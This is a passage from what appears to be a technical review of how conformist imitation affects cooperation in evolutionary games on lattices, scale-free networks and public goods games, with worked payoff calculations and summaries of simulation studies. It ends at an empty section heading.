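In a lattice game, a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours, so a cooperator can earn more than the defector next to it only by having more cooperating neighbours. Its advantage is greatest at a straight border, where the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and the defector has one. At T = 1.45, they earn 3 and 1.45. Where the border has a step, the cooperator and defector on either side of it have two each and earn 2 and 2.9. A lone cooperator sticking out from the border has one and earns 1, while the defectors on either side of it earn 2.9. Defectors therefore do better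 when the border is more ragged.

Conformists keep the border straight. A player with three neighbours of the other kind almost always switches when it updates, while a player on a straight stretch almost never does. Physicists call this effect surface tension, after the force that pulls a drop of water into a compact shape. It also makes small islands and the corners of the 20 by 20 block shrink.

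Copying a random neighbour, a rule physicists call the voter model, has no such effect. A cooperator on a straight border copies its one defecting neighbour in a quarter of its updates, so the border soon becomes ragged. Random copying favours neither strategy, so an island's expected size stays the same whatever its shape. *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension* (2001) treats the voter model as the standard example of a class of models in which regions of agreement grow without surface tension.

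Surface tension arises under strict majority rule, but *Algebraic coarsening in voter models with intermediate states* (2008) showed that it also appears when voters have to pass through an intermediate state between the two opinions.

### Which way the border moves

Surface tension affects cooperators and defectors equally, so the payoff-followers determine which side gains ground. Szolnoki and Perc analyze this for a nearly straight border with a single step, when payoff-followers are rare.

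If the players on both sides of the step are conformists, each has two neighbours of each kind and changes with probability one half. The step then wanders back and forth with no overall direction until it reaches a payoff-follower. Write Γ(z) for the Fermi probability that a payoff-follower copies a neighbour, where z is its own payoff minus the neighbour's. There are two cases:

- The payoff-follower is the defector at the step. It earns 2T, and the cooperator behind it in the straight part of the border earns 3R. It becomes a cooperator with probability Γ(2T − 3R), while the conformist cooperator across the step defects with probability 1/2.
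- The payoff-follower is the cooperator at the step. It earns 2R, and the defector across the step earns 2T. It becomes a defector with probability Γ(2R − 2T), while the conformist defector across the step cooperates with probability 1/2.

Adding the gains for cooperation and subtracting the losses gives

[Γ(2T − 3R) − 1/2] + [1/2 − Γ(2R − 2T)].

The halves cancel, so the border moves towards the defectors when Γ(2T − 3R) is greater than Γ(2R − 2T). With R = 1, the two values are equal when 2T − 3 = 2 − 2T, which gives T = 1.25.

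| T | Γ(2T − 3) | Γ(2 − 2T) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.998 | 0.982 | +0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.982 | 0.998 | −0.02 |
| 1.4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The sum leaves out the one-in-four chance that a payoff-follower picks the relevant neighbour, but including it would change the size of the result, not its sign.

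Cooperators can therefore spread even though T is above R. The calculation also predicts that they decline at T = 1.45, where the sum is −0.27, but in the simulation with 81 per cent conformists they took over nearly the whole lattice at that value.

A likely reason is that the calculation starts with a step already in place and ignores how new steps form. On a straight stretch at T = 1.45, a payoff-following defector earns 1.45 and the cooperator facing it earns 3. If the defector compares itself with that cooperator, it almost certainly switches to cooperation. A payoff-following cooperator there copies the defector facing it about once in five million comparisons.

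A defector who switches becomes a lone cooperator just beyond the border, and it may well switch back. Meanwhile, the defectors on either side of it each have two cooperating neighbours, so any of them that are conformists have an even chance of switching to cooperation at their next update. Payoff-followers therefore keep starting new rows of cooperators and almost never start new rows of defectors. In the simulation, payoff-followers made up 19 per cent of the players, so they were often neighbours, which the calculation assumes doesn't happen.

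### Too few conformists, or too many

Whether a cluster grows depends on its size as well as on T. Payoff-followers can add players all along the border, so their gain increases with the border's length, while surface tension removes about two players per round whatever the cluster's size. Suppose payoff-followers add an average of g players per round for each player on the border. A square cluster of side L has about 4L border players, so it grows roughly when 4Lg is more than 2, or L is more than 1/(2g). If g is 0.02, the square has to be more than 25 players wide. The tipping point on a lattice can therefore be the size of a single cluster, whereas in a well-mixed population it is a fraction of the whole population.

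This estimate helps explain the hump. The gain g comes from payoff-followers, so halving their number roughly halves g and doubles the width that a cluster needs. When nearly everyone conforms, few clusters are wide enough for payoffs to make them grow, and which strategy takes over depends on chance. When conformists are rare, the border becomes ragged and defectors exploit it. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that society does best when most people conform and a minority follows payoffs.

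That conclusion depends on how the minority learns. In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the same conformist rule on a lattice but replaced the payoff-followers with Q-learners, who estimate each choice's payoff from their own experience. They also let players give up 0.1 of their own payoff to reduce a defecting neighbour's by 0.5. Cooperation, counting both cooperators and punishers, was highest with about 40 per cent conformists and lowest with 80 per cent. Cooperators had nearly taken over with a similar share of conformists in Szolnoki and Perc's run.

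Fan and colleagues found that the Q-learners changed before the conformists did. With 80 per cent conformists, the few Q-learners tended to defect, and the conformists followed them. The punishers formed their own clusters and met few defectors to punish. A payoff-following defector on a straight border switches because it sees a cooperator earning more, but Q-learners never compare their payoffs with their neighbours', so they lack this reason to switch.

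### The donation game

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses nothing by helping a defector, which makes it easier for clusters to survive. In the donation game with R set to 1, a cooperator loses T − 1 by helping a defector, so S = −(T − 1). Szolnoki and Perc found that practically no cooperation survives in this game on a lattice without conformists when T is above 1. With enough conformists, cooperators were widespread at high values of T, and the hump appeared again, with average cooperation returning to about 50 per cent as ρ approached 1.

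The border calculation for this game works the same way. The cooperator at the step earns 4 − 2T, the defector across from it earns 2T, and the cooperator behind the defector earns 4 − T. The sum changes sign when 3T − 4 = 4 − 4T, which gives T = 8/7, or about 1.14, where the benefit of helping is eight times its cost. On straight stretches, however, the cooperator still does better as long as b > 2c, which here means T below 2. The donation game therefore also has the source of new rows that the step calculation ignores.

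### Giving popular strategies more weight

Conformity can smooth borders even if nobody ignores payoffs. In the model of Yang and Tian (2018), in *Enhancement of cooperation through conformity-driven reproductive ability*, every player compares payoffs with a random neighbour, and the probability of copying that neighbour is multiplied by a factor that depends on how many of the player's neighbours use the same strategy as the neighbour. A parameter H sets how sharply the factor responds, with smaller values giving a sharper response. For a player with four neighbours, the factor is:

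| Neighbours who use the strategy | H = 0.01 | H = 0.3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.55 |

At H = 10 the factor is nearly constant, so the model is close to ordinary payoff-based imitation. At H = 0.01 a player never copies a strategy that only one of its neighbours uses.

Yang and Tian used the weak prisoner's dilemma on a 100 by 100 lattice. When the temptation to defect, T, was 1.01, cooperation fell as H rose. When T was 1.05 or 1.09, cooperation was highest at an H of about 0.2. Both of these temptations are above the point at which cooperation disappears on an ordinary lattice, but well below the 1.5 that Szolnoki and Perc reached with fixed conformists.

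To see why an intermediate H works best, Yang and Tian set T = 1.05 and filled the left half of the lattice with cooperators and the right half with defectors. At H = 0.3, cooperators advanced and the border stayed smooth. At H = 10, defectors advanced and broke up the cooperative half into small clusters. At H = 0.01, almost nothing changed.

The factors in the table explain all three outcomes. On a straight border, a defector has one cooperating neighbour, which earns 3 to the defector's 1.05. At H = 0.3, a defector copies that neighbour about once in 116 rounds. When one does, the defectors on either side of it have two cooperating neighbours and copy the one across the border about once in eight rounds. The gaps in a new row therefore fill much faster than new rows begin, which keeps the border smooth. At H = 10, defectors on a straight stretch also switch about once in eight rounds,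 so new bumps appear as fast as the gaps beside old ones fill, and the border becomes ragged. At H = 0.01, defectors on a straight stretch never switch, so the border can't move.

Yang and Tian also tracked how many cooperating neighbours the players along the borders had, beginning from a random start. The average first fell from 2 to about 1.6. It then rose to 3.1 at H = 0.3, but stayed below 2 at H = 0.01 and H = 2. An intermediate H was also best for cooperation when all players updated at the same time, and on networks with a few highly connected players when payoffs were averaged over neighbours.

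### Mixing the two rules in every player

Players might also switch between the two rules from one update to the next. Lin, Li and Chen studied this option in a prisoner's dilemma on a network. They derived equations for the fraction of cooperators using the pair approximation, which tracks how often each kind of neighbouring pair occurs. Their results apply under weak selection, meaning that differences between strategies have only a small effect on how players update. The American Institute of Physics, which publishes the journal in which the paper appeared, summarises the results in *Mixed update rules point to the dynamics of cooperation in simulated populations* (2025).

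The population had a single stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators survived even when conformist updates were very rare, and the fraction of cooperators rose with the probability of conformity, whatever the benefit of cooperation.

This result has neither a hump nor a tipping point, which is odd for a model of conformity. Weak selection may explain why. Under Szolnoki and Perc's rule, a conformist can switch strategy without first meeting someone who plays the other one. If its response to the majority is very weak, it switches in about half of its updates, whatever its neighbours do. Conformist updates then push the population towards an even split between the two strategies, much as random mutation would.

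Suppose that a fraction α of updates are coin tosses of this kind and that payoff-based updates reduce cooperation at the rate 0.05x(1 − x). In a well-mixed population, x settles where

α(1/2 − x) = 0.05(1 − α)x(1 − x).

This gives 9 per cent cooperators when α is 0.01, 39 per cent when it is 0.1 and 49 per cent when it is 0.5. Cooperation survives at any α above zero and rises with α, as Lin, Li and Chen found, but in this simple version it never exceeds one half. If their conformist rule works the same way, their result mainly reflects noise and does not conflict with the hump in Szolnoki and Perc's model, where conformists respond very sharply to a majority.

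### Copying players further away

Smooth borders require players to learn from the same neighbours they play with. *The Influence of Conformity and Global Learning on Social Systems of Cooperation* (2025) tested this by rerunning Szolnoki and Perc's model in a version where players still played with their four nearest neighbours but could learn from 4, 12, 24 or 40 players around them.

When players learned from a wider area, cooperation generally suffered, and cooperators needed a larger share of conformists to dominate. Players could copy others from across a cluster's border, so the border became rough and defectors could enter the cluster. However, when T was above about 1.4 and more than about 80 per cent of players were conformists, cooperation did well when players learned from 12 or 24 others but failed when they learned from 40.

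In another version, conformists sampled random players from the whole lattice, and payoff-followers compared themselves with a random player from anywhere. Cooperators did not dominate on average at any T above 1 in this version, even though players still played only against their neighbours. With many conformists, most runs moved quickly to near-universal cooperation or near-universal defection. Larger samples made these two outcomes closer to equally likely, so average cooperation rose towards one half but not above it.

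Even when cooperators won, a few defectors usually survived. A payoff-following defector surrounded by four conformist cooperators earns 4T, more than any cooperator can, so it has no reason to change. Each of those conformists has three cooperating neighbours, so it follows the majority and keeps cooperating. This arrangement is stable, which explains why cooperators in Szolnoki and Perc's run took over almost all of the lattice.

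### Starting with fewer than half

Szolnoki and Perc started every run with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and the even odds of either strategy taking over at ρ = 1 depend on that choice. Mathematicians have studied the same rule on an infinite lattice, where everyone follows the majority and tosses a coin in a tie. *Majority dynamics and the median process* (2019) described it as widely believed but still unproved that the lattice ends up entirely cooperative from any random start above 50 per cent cooperators. By symmetry, it would end up entirely defecting from any start below. According to *Percolation in majority dynamics* (2019), researchers had shown that the threshold for cooperation to take over lies strictly between 0 and 1 and approaches one half as the number of dimensions grows.

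When cooperators are few and placed at random, they rarely form a local majority large enough to last. If half of 10,000 players start as cooperators, about 20 three-by-three blocks contain only cooperators. If 20 per cent do, only about one lattice in 200 contains such a block. In Szolnoki and Perc's run at T = 1.45, which started half cooperative, only one cluster of cooperators survived the early losses. With fewer initial cooperators or a smaller lattice, it would be more likely that none survived. Their threshold of about 1.5 therefore applies to populations that begin with many cooperators, but not necessarily to those that begin with few.

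The long-run state of a lattice of conformists also depends on how they handle ties. *Percolation in majority dynamics* notes that on an infinite square lattice that starts with equal shares of cooperators and defectors, players who toss a coin in a tie never settle, whereas players who keep their strategy eventually stop changing. For example, the corners of a square block of cooperators erode under the coin toss but never change if tied players keep their strategy.

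On a finite lattice, mixtures of cooperators and defectors can last under either rule. In the 2025 study of global learning, some lattices of only conformists still contained both strategies after 10,000 rounds. A stripe of cooperators that wraps around the lattice has no corners, so almost nobody on its border has a reason to change. *Coarsening and Bifurcations in Wide-Range Two-Dimensional Totalistic Cellular Automata* (2026) simulated majority rule with larger neighbourhoods on a 100 by 100 lattice and found that an even mix of the two states almost always ended with clusters of both. The clusters stopped changing once their borders were straight enough.

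The border calculations don't depend on the starting mix, because they involve only the players on either side of a border. Yang and Tian's half-and-half lattice illustrates this, since its cooperators began as one solid region and didn't have to form one by chance. Cooperators who arrived together as settlers would also begin as one region. If T is low enough for the border to move outwards and the settlement is large enough to outgrow its losses at the corners, it could spread through a population made up almost entirely of defectors.

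## Networks with a few highly connected players

On a square lattice everyone has four neighbours, but in real populations a few people have far more contacts than the rest. A player's degree is their number of partners, and a hub is a player with a very high degree. The usual model of such a network adds one player at a time. Each newcomer forms a fixed number of links and tends to choose players who already have many partners. This produces a scale-free network, in which the number of players with at least k partners falls roughly as 1/k². If each newcomer forms four links, the average degree is eight. A third of the players have only four partners, about one in 80 has 40 or more, and in a population of 10,000 the largest hub has several hundred.

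### Why hubs help when players copy payoffs

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, sum each player's payoffs over all partners, with R = 1 and P = 0. A cooperator with N partners, of whom N_D defect, earns N + (S − 1)N_D. A defector with the same partners earns T(N − N_D). When N varies, a well-connected cooperator can easily earn more than a poorly connected defector, even if a larger share of the defector's partners cooperate.

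In the weak prisoner's dilemma (S = 0) with T = 1.35, a cooperating hub with 200 partners, half of whom cooperate, earns 100, and a defecting hub with the same mix of partners earns 135. A player with eight partners can't earn more than 10.8, so each hub's neighbours copy it. As the defecting hub's neighbours switch to defection, it has fewer cooperators to exploit, and it earns only 27 when 10 per cent of them still cooperate. The cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours copy it, reaching 180 when 90 per cent of them cooperate. If the two hubs are linked, the defecting hub will probably copy the cooperating one when it next compares their payoffs.

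That comparison may take a long time, because a hub with 200 partners picks any particular one only once in 200 rounds on average. In a simulation with T = 1.5 from *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007), the last defecting hub switched to cooperation only after about 16,000 rounds. Its followers soon did the same, and cooperation rose sharply across the network.

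Links between hubs can help or harm cooperation. Santos and colleagues compared two kinds of scale-free network with the same numbers of partners per player. In one they shuffled the links at random, and in the other they kept the pattern that growth produces, in which the oldest and best-connected players tend to be linked to one another. Cooperation did better in the second. But defection can also spread through a link between hubs. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) found that cooperation depended on the number of hubs that cooperated, not the total number of hubs, and that direct links between hubs could make cooperation fragile.

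The mechanism also requires that a cooperator lose little when a partner defects. With S = 0, a cooperating hub with 200 partners, 140 of them defectors, earns 60. With S = −0.5 it loses 10, because its many partners multiply its losses as well as its gains. Santos and colleagues found that a negative S still strongly deterred cooperation on scale-free networks, even where a high T had little effect.

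Real players may not copy strategies based on payoffs in this way. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an experiment with 1,229 people on a lattice and a scale-free network. Cooperation was at the same level on both, and at a similar level to that in unstructured populations.

### How conformity reverses the flow of influence

Under payoff-based imitation, hubs influence their neighbours but are rarely influenced by them, because a hub almost never meets a poorly connected player who earns more. Conformist imitation ignores payoffs, so under the rule of Peña and colleagues, a hub can copy any neighbour whose strategy is in the majority around the hub, however low that neighbour's payoff.

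Their rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a fraction y of a cooperating hub's neighbours cooperate, and y is below one half. On a conformist update, the hub picks a defecting neighbour with probability 1 − y and copies it with probability (1 − y) − y. With conformity weight α, the hub therefore switches to defection in each round with probability

α(1 − y)(1 − 2y).

At α = 0.1, a hub with 30 per cent cooperating neighbours switches about once in 36 rounds. The formula doesn't include the hub's degree, so a hub with 200 partners is no less likely to switch than a player with ten. Its high payoff doesn't protect it from switching either.

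Conformity also harms cooperation by helping a defecting hub keep defecting. Once most of the hub's neighbours have copied it, it earns less, so under payoff-based imitation it becomes more likely to switch to cooperation. But a conformist update leaves it defecting, because most of its neighbours defect too. If it does copy a cooperating hub, a later conformist update may turn it back into a defector.

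Peña and colleagues tracked the best-connected player in a network of 10,000 with average degree 8 and T = 1.35. In a run without conformity, this hub started as a defector in a population split evenly between the two strategies. After the share of cooperators among its neighbours fell to about 30 per cent, the hub switched to cooperation and most of its neighbours followed. In a run with conformity (α = 0.1), the hub started as a cooperator, which should have helped cooperation. Many of its neighbours switched to defection in the first few rounds, and the hub copied one of them around the hundredth round. Cooperators soon disappeared from its neighbourhood.

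These are single runs chosen to illustrate the mechanism, but their timing roughly matches the formula. The early dip in cooperation decides the outcome. From a random start, cooperation usually falls at first because cooperators haven't yet formed groups. Hubs that follow payoffs can keep cooperating until cooperation recovers, whereas conformist hubs may switch to defection before the recovery begins.

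### Rings and scale-free networks compared

To see how general this is, Peña and colleagues ran the same model on scale-free networks and on rings, where each player is linked to the nearest few on either side. Both kinds of network had 10,000 players and an average degree of 4, 8 or 16. Half the players cooperated at the start, and α varied from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. For each setting, they ran the model 50 times for 10,000 rounds and then averaged cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

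Conformity helped cooperation on rings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation at which cooperators died out rose with α, and it rose more when players had eight neighbours than when they had four. As on the square lattice, conformity strengthened clusters of cooperators.

On scale-free networks, conformity raised cooperation at every temptation only when the average degree was 4 and α was below 0.3. Otherwise, it reduced cooperation at medium and high temptations but not at low ones. The reduction began at a lower temptation when α or the average degree was higher. With an average degree of 8 and α of 0.2 or more, scale-free networks had about as much cooperation as rings, so one conformist update in five was enough to remove the advantage of hubs.

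The snowdrift game gave similar results. On scale-free networks with average degree 8, conformity could even drive cooperators extinct when the cost of cooperating was high, where some would have survived without it. On rings where each player had eight neighbours, conformity helped cooperation only up to a certain cost of cooperating and harmed it above that.

The averages don't show how conformity changed the outcomes of individual runs. Peña and colleagues plotted 20 runs on scale-free networks with average degree 8 and T = 1.35. Without conformity, cooperation rose slowly in each run and levelled off at about 90 per cent. With conformity, each run went quickly to full cooperation or full defection. Manfredi and colleagues found the same split in public goods games on scale-free networks.

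### Starting just below or just above one half

Peña and colleagues found that, on scale-free networks with average degree 8, starting with 45 rather than 55 per cent cooperators could drastically change the outcome. Conformity could help cooperators who started in the majority, but it clearly harmed those who started in the minority. On rings, it helped cooperators even when they started in the minority.

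The difference arises partly because a player with eight neighbours sees a small, unreliable sample of the population, while a hub with 200 sees a much more reliable one. The table gives the chance that most of a player's neighbours cooperate, or that most defect, when the starting strategies are random. The remaining cases are ties.

| Cooperators at the start | 8 neighbours: most cooperate | 8 neighbours: most defect | 200 neighbours: most cooperate | 200 neighbours: most defect |
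|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 48% | 7% | 91% |
| 50% | 36% | 36% | 47% | 47% |
| 55% | 48% | 26% | 91% | 7% |

On a ring that starts with 45 per cent cooperators, a quarter of the players still have mostly cooperating neighbours, and clusters of cooperators can grow around them. On a scale-free network, nearly every large hub has a defecting majority among its neighbours from the first round. If the hubs conform, they tend to defect together, and their neighbours tend to follow.

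Results for purely conformist populations fit this explanation. When α was 1, so that payoffs made no difference, rings could keep a mixture of strategies even with 12 neighbours per player, whereas scale-free networks with an average degree above 5 always became uniform. Chance affected which strategy won only when the population started very close to an even split.

Hubs can favour uniform behaviour even when players don't copy the majority. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, showed that networks with hubs turn a prisoner's dilemma between pairs into something like a population-wide coordination game, while networks where everyone has the same degree let cooperators and defectors coexist. But the starting mix seems to have mattered much less when players copied others based only on payoffs. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary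 Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* reports that the gain in cooperation from unequal degrees was robust to the initial fraction of cooperators.

### Dividing payoffs by the number of partners

How much conformity harms cooperation on scale-free networks depends on the advantage hubs have without it. Hubs have this advantage because each player's payoffs are added up across all their games. If players instead compare payoffs per partner, playing more games no longer gives hubs an advantage.

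Szolnoki and colleagues used a model without conformity, on networks with an average degree of 4, and moved gradually from total payoffs to payoffs per partner. With total payoffs, cooperators dominated for every temptation T between 1 and 2. Players with many partners hardly ever changed strategy and passed theirs on to players with fewer. With payoffs per partner, only players with few partners passed on their strategies, and cooperation practically vanished above T = 1.2, much as it does when all players have the same degree.

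One reason is that a hub's payoff per partner is close to the population average. If a random half of the players cooperate, a cooperating hub with 200 partners in the weak prisoner's dilemma earns about 0.5 per partner. A cooperator with four partners earns 0.75 or more nearly a third of the time, so the hub will often compare itself with a neighbour who seems to be doing better.

Conformity also helps cooperation on these networks if each player's payoff is divided by their degree, the number of neighbours they have. Szolnoki and Perc put their fixed conformists on scale-free networks with average degree 4. As on the square lattice, cooperation rose with the share of conformists ρ and then fell back to about 50 per cent when everyone conformed. When payoffs were not divided, conformists made little difference or slightly reduced cooperation.

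They attribute the harm under total payoffs to conformists who happen to be defecting hubs. Such a hub never compares payoffs, so it keeps defecting even as its income falls, and because its followers also defect, it already agrees with the majority. The way their conformists respond when neighbours are almost evenly split matters most for hubs. If 99 of a conformist hub's 200 neighbours share its strategy, the hub switches almost every time it updates, whereas under Peña's rule it would switch in about one conformist update in 200.

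Dividing payoffs by the number of partners assumes that people judge success by the return on each relationship. Szolnoki and Perc defend this because keeping up many connections probably takes resources. Dividing also avoids a problem with total payoffs. As Peña and colleagues acknowledge, adding the same amount to every payoff in the game can change the outcome when players have different numbers of partners. Suppose each interaction lowers both players' payoffs by 0.5. The total for a cooperating hub with 200 partners, 60 of whom cooperate, goes from 60 to −40. The total for a cooperator with four partners, three of whom cooperate, goes from 3 to 1, which is now higher than the hub's. Per partner, the hub earned 0.3 and the other cooperator 0.75, and subtracting 0.5 from both leaves the gap unchanged.

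On the other hand, a trader with 200 customers and a small margin on each may well be richer than one with four customers and a large margin, and people may copy the richer trader. Dividing each player's payoff by their number of connections makes the network behave like a lattice rather than restoring the cooperation that hubs support under total payoffs. On a lattice, cooperation is weaker to begin with and conformity can improve it.

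### Letting the hubs follow payoffs

Another approach is to change who conforms rather than how players measure success. Szolnoki and Perc (2016), in *Leaders should not be conformists in evolutionary social dilemmas*, kept payoff per partner as the measure of success and compared several ways of choosing the conformists. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1 on networks of 10,000 players, and averaged the results for scale-free networks over 5,000 runs.

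As a benchmark, they chose conformists at random. They then made a player's chance of being a conformist either proportional to its degree, so that hubs were the most likely conformists, or equal to 1 − k/k_max, where k is the player's degree and k_max is the highest degree in the network. A further criterion, collective influence, also counts how well connected a player's partners are. In its simplest form, it subtracts one from each partner's degree, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the player's own degree minus one.

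Cooperation was highest when poorly connected players conformed. It was lower when conformists were chosen at random, and lower still when they were the players with the highest degree or the highest collective influence. In those last two cases cooperation still rose gradually with ρ, but Szolnoki and Perc attribute this to ρ approaching 1, where everyone conforms and either strategy can win. The ranking was the same on random networks with average degree 6, where degrees vary much less.

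The gain over random choice comes from exempting very few players from copying the majority. In a scale-free network of this size with average degree 4, fewer than 40 of the 10,000 players have 40 or more partners. If the largest hub has 200 partners, the formula gives a player with two partners a weight of 0.99, one with 20 partners 0.9 and one with 100 partners 0.5. Choosing the poorly connected is therefore almost the same as choosing at random, except that the largest hubs are much more likely to follow payoffs.

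Highly connected players, or hubs, matter because conformists copy the most common strategy among their partners, and a hub is a partner of hundreds of players. About half the players in such a network have only two partners. If both are cooperating hubs, a conformist will cooperate too, and if one hub cooperates and the other doesn't, it will choose at random. Each hub therefore has a large influence on that player, who has little influence on a hub with 200 partners. Conformity among players with few partners thus helps hubs spread their strategies. Szolnoki and Perc argue that this produces large uniform groups, which then compete, and that the cooperative groups win because their members get higher payoffs.

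Szolnoki and Perc also considered the true prisoner's dilemma, in which S is negative. With 70 per cent conformists, chosen mainly from poorly connected players, cooperation reached substantial levels over a range of T and S in which almost no cooperators survived without conformists. Conformist hubs still harmed cooperation when they used total payoffs.

Every player on a lattice has the same degree, so leaders were defined there by their teaching activity, a number between 0.01 and 1 that multiplies the chance that a payoff-following neighbour copies the player. Most players had low values and only a few were near 1. On a lattice of 640,000 players, cooperation was higher when the conformists came from those with low teaching activity, but only at intermediate values of ρ. The mechanism must be somewhat different here, because a conformist neighbour counts a leader's strategy as one vote,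 like anyone else's.

This remedy assumes that hubs conform less than other players. The model imposes this difference and doesn't explain how it would arise. Hubs might follow payoffs because they can compare the outcomes of more people. They might also conform more than others because more people are watching them, in which case cooperation would do worse than if conformity were spread at random. Szolnoki and Perc found that it made no difference whether they assigned conformists once at the start or anew at every update, so individuals don't need fixed learning rules, but conformity must still be rarer among hubs.

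### Hubs that change slowly

A hub can also be protected if it updates less often than its neighbours. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, studied this in the donation game with payoffs averaged over partners. Their model has no conformists. A player who updates copies a neighbour, with a slight preference for those who earn more. They asked how large the benefit of cooperation must be, relative to its cost, for selection to favour cooperation.

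When all players updated at the same rate, scale-free networks needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio of the four types of network tested to favour cooperation, and lattices needed the lowest. When each player's rate was inversely proportional to its degree, the order reversed. Scale-free networks then favoured cooperation at a ratio below the average degree, the usual threshold for networks where everyone has the same number of partners.

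Meng and colleagues explain the reversal by considering two hubs, each with its own neighbours. Cooperation has to become established at one hub, spread to that hub's neighbours, and then reach the other hub and its neighbours. A cooperating hub that updates as often as everyone else may copy a defector before its neighbours have copied its cooperation. One that updates rarely cooperates long enough for a cooperative cluster to form around it. A defecting hub that updates rarely also keeps its strategy for longer, but it gains less from this because its payoff falls as its neighbours copy it.

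Slow updating would also protect a hub against conformity. The cooperating hub with 30 per cent cooperating neighbours and α = 0.1 switched to defection about once in 36 rounds. If it had 200 partners and updated once every 200 rounds, it would switch about once in 7,000 rounds, giving its neighbours far more time to copy it.

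## Public goods games on networks

Conformity can smooth the borders of cooperative clusters and make hubs follow their neighbours, but most models that show this use two-player games. In a public goods game on a network, each player earns from several groups at once, and many members of those groups aren't neighbours the player could copy.

### The spatial public goods game

*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual set-up. Each player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours, and joins the groups its neighbours host. A player with k neighbours therefore plays k + 1 games, using the same strategy in all of them. On a square lattice, each player belongs to five groups of five. With c = 1, a cooperator contributes 5 and gets back r from its own contributions, so defecting gives a higher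 payoff whenever r is below 5.

A player's five groups have 25 places in total. The player fills five, each of its four neighbours fills two, each of the four diagonal players fills two, and each of the four players two steps away in a straight line fills one. Each place filled by another player who contributes adds r/5 to the player's payoff, so 60 per cent of the most a player can gain from others comes from players who aren't its neighbours.

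A conformist considers only its four nearest neighbours. If a defector's four neighbours all cooperate and the eight players beyond them all defect, the defector earns 1.6r. If the neighbours defect and the eight beyond them cooperate, it earns 2.4r. A conformist would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, although the second has more cooperators and gives the defector a higher payoff.

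Shared groups also link players who have no direct connection. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that cooperators on the square lattice survived at a lower r, relative to group size, in groups of five than in pairs. Cooperation did best with some noise in the copying when players interacted in pairs, but with almost none in larger groups on every regular network they tested.

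### Conformists on the square lattice

Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016), in *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, put fixed conformists and payoff-followers on a square lattice of up to 10,000 players. Half the players cooperated at the start. The payoff-followers used the Fermi rule with β = 2, and the conformists adopted their neighbours' majority strategy with a probability that depended on the size of that majority. They varied r from 3 to 6 and averaged 50 runs per setting.

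Without conformists, defectors took over when r was below 3.74 and cooperators when it was above 5.49, with a mixture in between. Some defectors therefore survived even when r was slightly above 5, where a player gets back more than it contributes. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r, while each of its neighbours earns 4.6r − 5, so the defector earns more until r reaches about 8.3.

Adding conformists narrowed the range of r in which the two strategies coexisted. The upper threshold fell to just under 4, but the lower one stayed near 3.75 until more than 85 per cent of players were conformists.

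| r | No conformists | With conformists | With very many conformists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | Neither strategy takes over | Defection wins at 20–70% conformists | Either can win from 80% |
| 4.0 | Mixture | Cooperation wins from about 80% | Either can win from 92% |
| 5.25 | Mixture | Cooperation wins | Either can win from 93% |

At r = 3.75, cooperators barely survive under payoff-based imitation, and a moderate number of conformists eliminates them. At higher r, conformists help cooperators eliminate the defectors. Javarone and colleagues conclude that with an intermediate share of conformists, such as half, the population ends up all cooperators or all defectors, whichever is closer to the mix that payoff-followers alone would have reached.

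At higher r, conformists help cooperation largely by removing steps in the borders between cooperators and defectors, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At r = 4, a cooperator on a straight border earns 9.4 and the defector facing it earns 5.6, but at a step the cooperator earns 7 and the defector next to it earns 8. Removing steps therefore leaves defectors fewer places from which to advance.

The same argument gives a rough threshold for r. The defector at the step earns 2r, the cooperator beside it earns 3r − 5, and the cooperator behind the defector earns 4r − 5. If payoff-followers are rare and conformists toss a coin in a tie, the border moves towards the defectors when 5 − 2r is less than r − 5, that is, when r > 10/3. In the simulations with at least 90 per cent conformists, defectors won when r was below 3.6 and cooperators won when it was above 3.78. The calculated threshold is slightly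 too low, perhaps because the calculation leaves out the early losses from a random start and the erosion of a cluster's corners.

Conformists also help to remove the last defectors. At r = 4, a lone payoff-following defector earns 16 and its neighbours earn 13.4, so it copies one of them only about once in 180 comparisons. Conformist neighbours don't copy the defector in the meantime, and it eventually switches to cooperation.

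For most of the range, r still decides the outcome even when conformists are a large majority. Its influence weakens only when payoff-followers become very rare, and disappears when there are none. At r = 5.25, a player gains by contributing no matter what others do, yet lattices with at least 93 per cent conformists sometimes ended in full defection.

The change from defection to cooperation also becomes more abrupt. With few conformists, the lattice moves gradually from defection to cooperation as r rises, passing through mixtures with a growing share of cooperators. Once there are enough conformists to eliminate these mixtures, a small rise in r can switch the whole population from defection to cooperation. At r = 3.75 with 90 per cent conformists, about half the runs ended in cooperation and the rest in defection.

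### Rings, small worlds and hubs

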